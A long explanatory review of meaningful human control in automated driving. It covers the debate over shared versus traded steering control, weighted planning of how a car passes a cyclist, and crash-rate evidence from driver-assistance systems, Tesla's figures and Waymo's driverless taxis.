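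In a second simulation, the software compared four paths, consisting of a close, a medium and a wide pass, and staying behind. It averaged each person's score over the whole path and combined the averages as

S = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the averages for the three people and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each person counts. With equal weights, the close pass won and staying behind came last.

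That result is hard to reconcile with the experts' answers. Suryana describes the close pass as favouring the driver's convenience and showing limited regard for the cyclist, whom most of the experts had put first. Suryana writes in the dissertation's conclusions that the safety of vulnerable road users consistently had the highest weight, but in this comparison everyone had equal weight.

Averaging may be part of the problem. If the cyclist's score is 0.3 for two frightening seconds and 1 for the other 18 seconds of a trip, the average is still 0.93. A wide pass is better for the cyclist but lowers the lawmaker's score, because it takes the car further over the line. Suryana also multiplies the total by a "balance" factor, which shrinks when the weights are uneven and reaches zero if someone has no weight at all. But for any given set of weights, this factor is the same for all four paths,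 so it cannot raise a fairer path above the others.

The simulations show that a planner can work with reasons in this form, and that engineers can add them without rebuilding the software that steers the car. They also expose choices that are usually hidden in code. Small changes in the weights made the software pick a different path, so whoever sets the weights is deciding how close a car may come to a cyclist. Suryana acknowledges that the curves still need calibration with real people, and that the test involved only one cyclist and no oncoming traffic.

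### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, including David Abbink, the advocate of haptic shared control, take a less mathematical approach. They propose four properties that designers can aim for in any system that combines people and AI.

The designers should first define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate. This "moral" operational design domain adds values and social norms to what an ordinary one covers. For the car behind the cyclist, the manufacturer would have to decide in advance whether the car may ever cross a solid line, and for whose benefit.

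People and machines also need compatible models of the situation and of each other's roles. If the driver thinks the car has detected a cyclist and is waiting for a gap, but the car has not detected the cyclist, both may fail to prevent a collision.

A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues imagine a car that would have trouble meeting this standard. Its maker advertises that it can normally complete a whole trip by itself, but the driver has to supervise constantly and take over on request. The car does not check whether the driver is paying attention. The driver therefore has a lot of responsibility, but the design does little to help them exercise it.

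Finally, what the machine does should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who know they are morally responsible. If the car crosses the line, an investigator should be able to find out who approved the rule that allowed it, and that person should have known they were answerable for it.

These properties are more specific than tracking and tracing, but they still leave much to judgement. For example, a manufacturer could formally meet the first property by writing down a moral design domain that permits close passes.

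### Whose reasons win

The conditions refer to "relevant" reasons and people, and critics can fairly ask who decides which are relevant. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple rule as an illustration. The car should respond to the most immediate reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. Traffic law therefore outranks a passenger's plans, which outrank a momentary wish to accelerate.

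Two invented drivers who come across a wrecked car at night illustrate the rule. Lucy is driving manually in fog and would have hit the wreck, but her car steers around it because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to keep going straight. John has the automation on and wants to drive past without helping. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on a safety vest and help, because the legal duty to rescue outranks his plan to go home.

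Many people would welcome Lucy's car and resent John's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not necessarily campaigning for cars like John's, and that a different rule could give more weight to individual freedom. They think reasonable people and policymakers may disagree about the choice. Santoni de Sio and colleagues similarly hold that society has to decide which reasons count, and that the decision should not be final.

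This reply is reasonable, since no formula could settle such disputes, but it means a car can pass the tracking test under one set of priorities and fail under another. Ranking reasons by distance also does not show what to do when a law conflicts with the value it exists to protect, as in the case of the cyclist. The rule keeps the car behind the line because the law outranks the passenger's hurry. Yet most of Suryana's experts thought the cyclist's safety mattered more than the lawmaker's intentions, and protecting vulnerable people is itself a value at the distant end of the scale.

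Another worry is that recognising such conflicts would take more understanding than a car has. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio answer that the car doesn't have to do this alone, because people, road signs and good design are also part of the system. For example, a road authority could mark where cars may cross the line to pass a cyclist.

### Control or only accountability

John's steering wheel spins freely in his hands, so it seems odd to say that his car is under human control. One could object that the theory is about who is responsible for a car's behaviour, and that "control" is the wrong word for this.

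The Delft group answers with the tracking condition, which concerns how the car behaves on the road, not who is held responsible after a crash. A company might accept full responsibility for every crash, but its cars would still fail the condition if they ignored cyclists. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe their theory as "a control philosophy, not an operational control theory". It specifies a relationship between people and machines that preserves responsibility without requiring anyone to operate the controls.

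That answers the objection, but it offers less to people who care about their own agency. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reject the idea that someone controls a car merely because it carries out their general plans, since that person may not understand how it does so. They therefore require that somebody understands how, but this may be an engineer the passenger never meets. A car can thus be under meaningful human control while the person inside has no more influence over the driving than a passenger on a bus.

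### Measuring the conditions

If nobody can measure tracking and tracing, a manufacturer can just declare that its cars satisfy them. In 2019, Calvert and colleagues devised a way to score tracing. Assessors rate four things from 0 to 5: whether anyone or anything exerts operational control, how involved a human is, how well that person understands the system, and how well they understand their moral responsibility for it. Assessors take the best score anyone involved achieves on each, but no later score can exceed an earlier one, so high involvement cannot make up for poor understanding.

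Santoni de Sio and colleagues report scores for a car that can switch between manual and automated driving. It scored 5 for operational control and 4 for human involvement, but only 2 for each kind of understanding, so its final score was 2 out of 5. The scores show that the weakness is in understanding, but they depend on the assessors' judgement, and another group might choose different ones.

Tracking is easier to observe, because engineers can compare a car's movements with what people wanted it to do. In a simulator study described in the next section, Suryana found that data on steering and reaction times gave some indication of tracking but could not show whether drivers felt responsible. One proposition accompanying the dissertation is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". That fits a standard that comes in degrees, but it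 would be awkward for a regulator who must approve or reject a car.

### How cars on the road compare

Suryana concludes from the interviews with Tesla drivers described earlier that Autopilot and Full Self-Driving do not fully satisfy either condition. Drivers reported that the cars had trouble with glare, rain and faded lane markings and sometimes braked for no reason, which are failures of tracking. Tracing failed less obviously, because accepting responsibility did not keep drivers able to exercise it. They generally knew that they were responsible, and one said that a wrecked car would be his own fault and not Tesla's. But many became less ready to intervene as they came to trust the system, and some hung weights on the steering wheel to fool its sensors.

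Training could help with this, but it is unclear who should provide it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who complained that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure buyers understand their cars' assistance systems. Some doubted that people could learn to supervise automation at all, and did not want supervision to become a main part of the driver's job.

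Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, argue that the shortfall extends to regulation. Drawing on a workshop with specialists from several fields, they describe rules that lag behind what automated vehicles can do, unclear accountability, drivers who lack understanding and training, and new types of accident. The participants agreed that meaningful human control was essential to solving these problems, though the organisers had used the same concept to identify them. Calvert and Zgonnikov also supervised Suryana's dissertation, so both negative verdicts come from the Delft group.

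Calvert and Zgonnikov want regulators to assess drivers and vehicles continuously, update safety certificates and communicate more closely with manufacturers. A single approval before sale provides little information about a car whose software may change several times a year, or about a driver who learned to use an earlier version.

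## Whether sharing control works better than taking turns

Most automated cars on sale still need a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Their designers have to choose whether that person shares control by steering along with the machine, or takes turns with it, standing by while it steers. David Abbink and Joost de Winter debated this choice in front of students at Delft over ten years, with Abbink arguing for sharing and de Winter for taking turns. They then published the debate, with Petermeijer as arbiter.

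Abbink and De Winter have run several of the experiments together, so they mostly disagree about which moments of driving should matter most when comparing shared control with taking turns. Abbink cares most about the moment when automation fails and the driver has to cope. De Winter gives more weight to routine driving, where he thinks sharing control achieves little, and to emergencies, where he thinks drivers do harm.

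### Routine driving

Abbink's evidence from routine driving is a simulator study he published with Mulder and Boer in 2012. On a road with mild curves, drivers with light haptic guidance strayed less far from the middle of the lane than drivers who steered unaided. They also did better than the guidance alone, which kept the car on the road when people let go of the wheel but didn't steer very accurately. Abbink concludes that the driver and the machine together outperform either one alone.

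That comparison somewhat understates how well the machine can steer, because engineers had made the guiding forces light enough for a driver to correct. De Winter points out that in the same study, guidance that drivers could hardly override kept the car in its lane better than people did. The study also did not test traded control.

The gains from guidance are also small. In *Should drivers be operating within an automation-free bandwidth?*, Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) had 32 people complete five simulator drives, one without guidance and four with different kinds. Drivers were on average 23 centimetres from the centre of the lane without guidance, and 14 and 16 centimetres with two of the kinds. De Winter argues that if accuracy were the aim, a machine could achieve it without a driver. A 2008 study by de Winter, Abbink and others found that a haptic pedal made the gap to the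 car in front vary slightly more.

Drivers may also use the extra safety to go faster. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (2017), Melman, de Winter and Abbink had 24 people drive a simulated car along 13.9 kilometres of curved road. The car was 1.8 metres wide, and the lane between the cones was 2.2 metres wide. Drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with continuous steering guidance and 105.7 km/h without it. The guidance kept them 1.3 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane, but a crash at the higher speed would involve about 15% more energy.

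Adaptive cruise control also led drivers to go faster in the 1998 study described earlier, so this effect is not a reason to prefer taking turns. Designers can also prevent it, since drivers did not speed up significantly when the guidance faded above a set speed, or when it acted only after the car had strayed from the middle of the lane. De Winter prefers a limiter that makes speeding impossible.

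Abbink expects people who share control to keep their driving skills. Research on how people learn movements gives some reason to doubt this, because physically guiding someone through a movement often doesn't help them learn it and may get in the way. De Winter suspects that sharing control could even have a worse long-term effect than taking turns, but neither of them has evidence from drivers over months or years.

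### Failures without warning

Abbink has stronger evidence about what happens when automation fails. In a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and co-workers, the automation stopped steering without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, but according to de Winter and colleagues, every driver who had left the steering to the automation went off the road.

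De Winter objects that this is unlikely, because the sensors would have to fail completely at the worst possible place while the driver misunderstood both the system's limits and their own responsibility. The study does not measure how often this happens, but it may be less unusual than he suggests, given what Tesla drivers said in interviews about glare, faded lane markings and becoming less ready to intervene.

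Few researchers have directly compared sharing control with taking turns. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2019) did so for takeovers in *Transitions of control authority between highly automated driving and manual control*. Their 30 drivers had to resume control and steer around a stationary car that they would otherwise hit in five or seven seconds. The results were mixed when the automation kept guiding the wheel during the takeover. Drivers held a steadier position in the lane but left less room beside the car they were trying to avoid.

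Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, also tested mistakes by the driver. Eleven people drove a simulator at 36 km/h along a road with ten obstacles per run. Two were invisible to the driver and another two to the automation, so the driver and the machine had to cover for each other. Drivers met 330 obstacles under each arrangement. They hit 6 with haptic shared control, 10 with an autopilot that they switched on and off with a button, and 22 with a safety system that took over only when it predicted a collision.

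The three did not differ significantly overall in statistical terms. When the automation missed an obstacle, the autopilot did slightly better than shared control, with one hit in 66 cases compared with two. The drivers knew that the automation would miss two obstacles on every run, so they had good reason to watch the road. Taking turns can evidently work for a driver who expects a failure within the next minute, but the owner of a reliable car may not see one for weeks.

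The safety system did badly when only the machine could see the obstacle, and the car hit it 19 times out of 66. Drivers kept their hands on the wheel, and some may have resisted a swerve that made no sense to them. De Winter means this kind of interference when he says that a person in the loop adds errors of their own.

### One second to swerve

De Winter uses a study of emergency steering for his main calculation. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 48 people aged 20 to 30 drove a simulator at a constant 60 km/h. Pedestrians, deer and vehicles entered the lane from the right and stopped about one second ahead of the car. The automation then steered left around them.

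The researchers divided the drivers into three groups of 16. For one group, the system disconnected the steering wheel from the road wheels during the swerve, so the driver could feel the manoeuvre but not change it. The other two groups could override the haptic guidance, which had a stiffness of 18.5 newton metres per radian for one group and 6 for the other.

For every driver, the automation handled eight obstacles correctly and then failed once. For half of each group, it did not respond to a real obstacle, and for the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic although the lane ahead was clear. The table gives the number of collisions.

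| Who controls the swerve | Automation works (128 cases per group) | Automation swerves for no reason (8 cases) | Automation ignores an obstacle (8 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation alone | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Driver with strong guidance | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Driver with weak guidance | 29 | 3 | 2 |

When drivers could override the automation more easily, they more often stopped its wrong swerves but also more often spoiled its correct ones. With strong guidance, drivers recognised the wrong swerve but said they could not overpower the wheel in time.

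De Winter asks what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation were right in 99% of them and swerved wrongly in the rest. The expected number of collisions is

N[ra + (1 − r)b]

where N is the number of emergencies, r is the share that the automation gets right, a is the collision rate when it is right and b is the rate when it is wrong. The first two columns of the table supply the rates. With weak guidance, for example, a is 29/128, or 0.227, and b is 3/8, or 0.375. The three results are

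- automation alone: 1,000 × (0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1) = 10
- strong guidance: 1,000 × (0.99 × 0.047 + 0.01 × 0.875) ≈ 55
- weak guidance: 1,000 × (0.99 × 0.227 + 0.01 × 0.375) ≈ 228

On these figures, making the system easy for drivers to override would cause more than 200 extra collisions. De Winter adds that automation alone would still do best if it were right only 75% of the time. That is correct, but by a small margin, with 250 collisions for automation alone against 254 and 264 for the alternatives.

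Two arrangements, 1 and 2, produce equal numbers of collisions when

r = (b₁ − b₂) / [(b₁ − b₂) + (a₂ − a₁)]

Automation alone and weak guidance result in equal numbers of collisions at 0.625 / (0.625 + 0.227), or about 73%. Strong guidance equals automation alone at about 73% and weak guidance at about 74%, so the whole ranking reverses within about one percentage point. At 70%, weak guidance has the fewest collisions, at 271, followed by strong guidance with 295 and automation alone with 300.

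These thresholds depend on very few people. If one more of the eight drivers with weak guidance had failed to stop the false swerve, automation alone would have outperformed weak guidance until reliability fell to 69%. The thresholds also depend on the type of failure. If the automation misses real obstacles instead of detecting false ones, strong guidance outperforms automation alone once reliability drops below about 84%, although the differences between the groups in that test were not statistically significant.

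### Faults outside emergencies

De Winter's calculation covers only emergencies, but the false swerves in the experiment happened when there was no emergency. A system that can swerve for no reason could do so at any time, so the number of false swerves depends on how far the car drives, not on how many emergencies occur.

Suppose a driver meets a real emergency once in 100,000 kilometres, a rate invented for illustration. For 99% of the car's swerves to be correct, it could make only one false swerve in 9.9 million kilometres. Weak guidance becomes safer than automation alone if the car makes more than about 36 false swerves for every 100 real emergencies, or one in roughly 276,000 kilometres. The 99% requirement is therefore much stricter than it sounds. De Winter may still be right that engineers can meet it, and a system that acts only when very sure would make few false swerves.

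The study also leaves out the hours of automated driving between emergencies, since its participants steered by themselves until an obstacle appeared. They could not brake, and because the researchers had told them that the automation would always help, its failures were probably harder to handle. The experiment therefore shows only whether a driver should be able to override an emergency manoeuvre, not whether people should share control for a whole trip.

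Abbink wants to keep emergency systems out of the debate for a similar reason, because they act only when a person could not react in time. De Winter accuses him of excluding the example that disproves his case. Abbink has the stronger argument, since a car could share the steering on an ordinary road and still take over in the last second before a crash. Designers would have to decide how such a car switches from a force the driver can resist to one they cannot. Bhardwaj, Lu and their co-authors suggest making the guidance stiffer when the automation is more confident, which works only if that confidence is justified.

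### Overtaking with a car that misses a motorcyclist

A newer experiment, which Abbink co-authored, comes closer to the failures that worry him. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people a virtual-reality headset and a force-feedback steering wheel. Their car travelled at a constant 50 km/h on a two-lane road and had to overtake slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. Once in every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected them, and gave no warning.

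Each person drove four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control. With traded control, a light push on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the automation gradually resumed control once the driver had stopped pushing for a second.

Drivers reacted to the failure much faster when they shared control than when they traded it, a difference of 1.33 standard deviations. With traded control, they also came closer to hitting the motorcyclist, measured by the time left before a collision, though this difference was smaller (0.35 standard deviations). Their hardest push on the wheel was also stronger, which suggests that they corrected later and more roughly.

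After each drive, people rated statements about the car from 1 to 10. They felt less understood by the car when their steering force opposed the automation's. The automation followed a fixed path and did not adapt, so how understood drivers felt depended on how well the path and the forces happened to suit them. A manufacturer could make drivers feel understood by tuning the steering, even if the car had no information about what they wanted.

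Drivers who intervened more often did not feel more responsible. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high with both forms of control, perhaps because the researchers had told everyone to intervene when the car behaved unsafely. The researchers had predicted 15 links between behaviour and ratings, but the results supported only the one about opposing forces. One other link was significant, but in the reverse of the predicted direction. Drivers who reacted later felt more in control, so a driver's sense of control is evidently a poor predictor of how quickly they will respond.

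The sample was small, and most participants were students or worked in academia. They could not brake or accelerate, and the automated drives took less than 15 minutes in total. Both systems were basic and lacked the alerts that a commercial car might give. The way the researchers measured reaction times may partly explain the difference between the systems. With shared control, they counted a reaction as soon as the driver's force opposed the machine's, but with traded control they waited until the driver had taken over. This problem does not affect the measure of time left before a collision, so that result is more convincing.

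Every automated drive contained a failure, so people also had little chance to become complacent. Taking turns normally works worst when drivers stop paying attention, but here it did worse than sharing control even with drivers who expected trouble. A month of driving with rare failures would be a harder test of both arrangements, especially since Petermeijer notes little evidence that having their hands on a guided wheel keeps drivers attentive.

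Opposing forces can also annoy people so much that they switch the system off. In a test-track experiment that de Winter and colleagues describe, Petermeijer and co-workers (2022) had a car follow a path close to a parked vehicle. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched off the automation. Those with shared control could steer further away and keep the assistance on, but they had to push against the wheel. They still preferred shared control. The comparison was fairer than most because both arrangements used the same automation in a real car, but it covered only one situation.

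### Simple roads and complex ones

Petermeijer thinks his colleagues De Winter and Abbink have each assumed the kind of road that suits their argument. De Winter imagines automation that can already handle most surroundings or soon will, while Abbink imagines automation that keeps encountering situations it cannot handle. Petermeijer proposes that designers choose between sharing control and taking turns according to how complex the surroundings are for the machine.

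His recommendation depends on how much warning the driver will get. On a simple road, such as a quiet motorway, the automation can detect its limits early and give a long warning, and drivers with plenty of time make few mistakes. He therefore recommends taking turns there, provided that the car can also bring itself to safety. In moderately complex surroundings, the length of the warning is unpredictable, so sharing control is better because the driver is already steering. In a crowded city centre, he expects even shared control to fail, leaving the driver to manage alone.

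Petermeijer drew this as a set of curves and called them hypothetical. The experiments fit them loosely. Automation did best in the emergency study, where the right action was obvious, and sharing control did best when the car made mistakes among other traffic. But no study has properly tested the proposal, which would require comparing sharing control with trading it on roads ranging from simple to complex.

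He also expected traded control to suit more roads as technology improved. Since 2022, Waymo's taxis have carried the public without a driver in San Francisco and other cities, the kind of surroundings where he thought people would have to drive unaided. In these taxis, automation replaces the driver rather than sharing control or taking turns.

This does not show that a driver can safely take turns with a machine in a city, because nobody in a Waymo has to take over within seconds. Waymo's cars can also get advice from remote workers, and the company chooses where they operate. An owner who drives wherever they like, in a car that may not detect its own mistakes, has neither safeguard.

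Waymo's experience also casts doubt on the idea that motorways are simple. Aguilar Prieto reported that the company paused motorway driving throughout the United States in November 2026 but continued its service on city streets. A motorway has no pedestrians and few junctions, but a car that reaches confusing roadworks at 100 km/h has less time to work out what to do and fewer safe places to stop. Petermeijer's condition that the car must be able to bring itself to safety may therefore matter more than how much is happening around it.

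Petermeijer argued that drivers in cities should either share control or keep their hands near the wheel at all times. That limit still largely applies to private cars, even though Tesla and several Chinese carmakers now sell supervised systems that steer through city streets, and Tesla's lets drivers take their hands away from the wheel. Waymo's progress offers little reassurance to owners of these cars, because they still have to notice whatever the system misses.

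## What the crash record shows about each arrangement

Experiments with a few dozen people can show how drivers respond when automation fails, but not how often real cars crash. Researchers estimate crash rates by dividing the number of crashes by the distance driven, or by a proxy for distance. The result depends heavily on which crashes they count and whose driving they use for comparison.

### Emergency braking and other driver support

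The largest study of driver support comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data and the research organisation MITRE analyses it. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) draws on nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these records to police reports from 16 American states and found 7.7 million of the vehicles in the reports.

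PARTS had no mileage for these cars, so it used another kind of crash as a substitute. Emergency braking should stop a car from running into the vehicle ahead, but it shouldn't affect how often someone else runs into the back of it. The number of times that cars are hit from behind therefore gives a rough idea of how much they drive in traffic. The estimated reduction in crashes is

1 − (S₁/C₁) / (S₀/C₀)

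where S is the number of cars that hit the vehicle ahead, C is the number that another vehicle hit from behind, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for cars with and without emergency braking. If cars without it hit 100 vehicles for every 100 times they were hit themselves, and cars with it hit only 50, the reduction is 50%. PARTS also adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

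Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often, and had 55% fewer such crashes with moderate or worse injuries. For the newest cars, from 2021 to 2023, the reduction in these injury crashes was 58.5%, which PARTS's summary *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury* presents as "up to 60%". The reduction in fatal and serious crashes was smaller, at 42%. PARTS suggests that these crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems can do little about.

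Other kinds of support achieved less. Emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced injury crashes with them by 8.5%. Lane-keeping assistance reduced road-departure crashes by about 5%, while lane-departure warnings alone had no clear effect. The PARTS data recorded only the equipment a car had when it left the factory, and many drivers switch lane-keeping off, so it may reduce road-departure crashes by more than 5% when it is on.

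The method would overstate the benefit of emergency braking if cars that brake suddenly were hit from behind more often. But *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), which had mileage data, found the same 49% reduction for the Nissan Rogue on motorways, so a large error is unlikely.

The benefit is large but limited to crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. Waymo points out that these are only about a quarter of all crashes, so halving them prevents about one crash in eight. These results are also of little use in judging Toyota's Guardian, which would act earlier and steer as well as brake.

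### BMWs and Nissans with supervised automation

Cicchino, a researcher at the IIHS, mainly wanted to know whether supervised automation prevents crashes that emergency braking and lane-keeping don't. She compared Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with and without ProPILOT Assist, and BMW and Mini models from 2013 to 2017 with and without Driving Assistant Plus. She counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes, the types these systems might prevent, in police reports from 17 states, and looked first at motorways, where drivers use the systems most.

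BMWs with supervised automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes than BMWs with lane-keeping alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than Rogues with emergency braking alone, and 25% fewer lane-departure crashes than Rogues with lane-keeping alone. Both Nissan differences were on the edge of statistical significance.

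Cicchino then compared crashes on roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less. Drivers seldom use ProPILOT Assist there, and below 37 mph its lane-centring works only behind another vehicle. Rogues with the system still had 43% fewer rear-end crashes and 31% fewer lane-departure crashes than those with the simpler equipment. If the system were preventing the crashes, this advantage should have shrunk or disappeared on these roads. Something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible, and it could explain the motorway results too.

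Headlights may partly explain the difference in lane-departure crashes on motorways. IIHS (2024) reports that the difference was greatest in the dark and that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights. People who pay extra for the system may also drive more carefully.

The slow-road result may also be partly an artefact of where people drove. Cicchino knew how far the cars had travelled but not on which roads. If owners of cars with ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on motorways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads because they drove there less, and her motorway figures would understate the system's benefit. The lower crash rate therefore can't be credited to ProPILOT Assist, though the study doesn't prove the system is useless.

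Other evidence also suggests a small effect at best. An earlier study found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, according to Cicchino. In the PARTS data, cars with lane centring ran off the road about as often as cars with lane-keeping alone. The IIHS president, David Harkey, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

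Cicchino calculates that only 6% of American crashes in 2021 happened on interstate motorways and were of types relevant to a motorway system. If drivers used such a system for half of their motorway miles, it could prevent at most 3% of all crashes, even if it never failed and emergency braking prevented none of the relevant ones.

### Tesla's figures

The cars that Cicchino studied are now old, and newer systems such as Tesla's FSD may do better. Tesla publishes how far its cars travel per "major collision", a severe crash such as one that sets off an airbag. The table combines figures from Electrek and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

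| Who is driving | Miles per major collision | How many times further FSD goes |
|---|---|---|
| FSD with a supervising driver | 5.3 million | – |
| A driver in a Tesla with active safety features, such as emergency braking | 2.2 million | 2.4 |
| A driver in a Tesla without these features | 855,000 | 6.2 |
| The average American driver | 660,000 | 8.0 |

Tesla's headline uses the last row, but much of that gap is not due to FSD. Tesla drivers with active safety features already go more than three times as far between major collisions as the average driver. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman points out that the average American car is more than 12 years old, and he dismisses the report as "marketing puffery". Tesla also counts its own crashes from data its cars transmit, but estimates the national rate from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one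 car needed towing. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office questions the company's safety claims, including one of "85% less crashes".

Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct one. It is also more relevant here, because it compares supervised automation to a person driving a similar car with driver support. FSD has about 58% fewer major collisions in this comparison. In Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European regulators, the reduction ranges from 40% to 69% depending on the type of road.

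But drivers choose when to switch FSD on. If a driver takes over when heavy rain begins, the most dangerous miles are counted as manual driving. Suppose, for illustration, that a car has a major collision once in 4 million miles in easy conditions and once in 1 million miles in hard ones, with or without FSD. If 90% of FSD miles but only 40% of manual miles are easy, FSD will appear to have 54% fewer major collisions per mile, although it makes no difference to safety. Comparing similar roads removes some of this bias, but Tesla acknowledges that its figures do not account for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of a manoeuvre, and that they do not show cause and effect.

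The European figures have the same weakness and cover far less driving. Tesla claims that FSD had 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving over 65 million kilometres in five countries (Thai, 2026). At Tesla's North American rate, that distance would produce only about eight major collisions.

### Two measurements of Waymo

Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes with injuries over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. They had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers, which is the 95% reduction the company advertises. The counts include injuries to anyone involved, whoever was at fault.

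*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes a separate comparison by IIHS researchers, in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. Both studies use the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA and the mileage that Waymo publishes, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless distance | 271.3 million miles | About 50 million miles |
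| Main outcomes | Crashes with any injury; crashes with serious injury or death | Crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Human benchmark | Police reports, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most; injury crashes also adjusted for underreporting | Police reports from the whole urban area, with no adjustment |
| Result | 82% and 95% fewer | 68% fewer |

The headline figures differ mostly because they count different kinds of crashes. The IIHS total includes crashes that only damaged vehicles, often because someone else ran into a Waymo car. When Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

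The studies also deal differently with crashes that people never report. A driverless taxi company has to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, whereas about a third of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, and without that correction its 82% reduction would fall to about 74%. Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor incidents from the companies' reports. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from Waymo and other companies, and judged that 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police. Those judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against the automated cars.

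The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where the IIHS study found only 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries. The IIHS study compared Waymo's cars, which worked mostly in the city itself, with drivers across a wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense districts where its taxis drive most and where people crash more often. Part of the gap again comes from counting different kinds of crashes, since the IIHS data show about three-quarters fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

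In Austin, the IIHS found that Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than people. That figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, and one fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate 48% below people's. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

### What the driverless figures leave out

Neither study covers motorways, so the record cannot show whether California was right to order Waymo off them. It also cannot yet show how many deaths driverless cars prevent. At the human rate in the IIHS data, about six vehicles would be in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, and Waymo accepts that this is too few miles to draw a firm conclusion about deaths alone.

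Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, which lowers the injury count. This probably explains only a small part of the result, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

The results apply only to Waymo, because other companies do not publish enough mileage data for a comparable study. Fortune (2026) estimates that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. Companies and ordinary drivers record different things, so the fourfold difference is unreliable, but it gives no reason to assume that every driverless taxi is as safe as Waymo's.

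### The comparison that would decide between support and replacement

Waymo's benchmark is the average driver in the cars people already own. Some of those drivers are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many of their cars are too old to have automatic emergency braking. The record shows that replacing this driving with Waymo's prevents crashes, but it doesn't directly show whether that prevents more crashes than giving the same people new cars with the best available driver support.

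The closest attempt to answer that is a study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re. According to Waymo, it compared insurance claims against its taxis over 25 million miles with claims against all human-driven cars and against those from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the whole fleet and 90% fewer than the newer cars. Its claim rate was therefore 8% of the fleet's and 10% of the newer cars'. These figures imply that the newer cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than the whole fleet, which is a useful improvement but much smaller than Waymo's.

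The study has weaknesses. Cars from 2018 to 2021 had early versions of driver support, and some had none. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, a 2024 review, also notes that an earlier Swiss Re study had to estimate how far insured people drove, so its claim rate for human drivers may be inaccurate.

According to the review, that earlier study found 3.26 property damage claims per million miles for human drivers and 0.78 for Waymo. The mileage estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of about four to account for the whole difference.

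Rear-end crashes allow another rough comparison. Emergency braking roughly halves the number of times a car runs into the one ahead. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars did this 91% less often than human drivers. That figure is based on only two crashes, but the low end of its statistical range is still a 63% reduction. Waymo's advantage is probably larger at junctions, where emergency braking helps less. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over 56.7 million miles, and Waymo reported the same reduction over 271.3 million miles.

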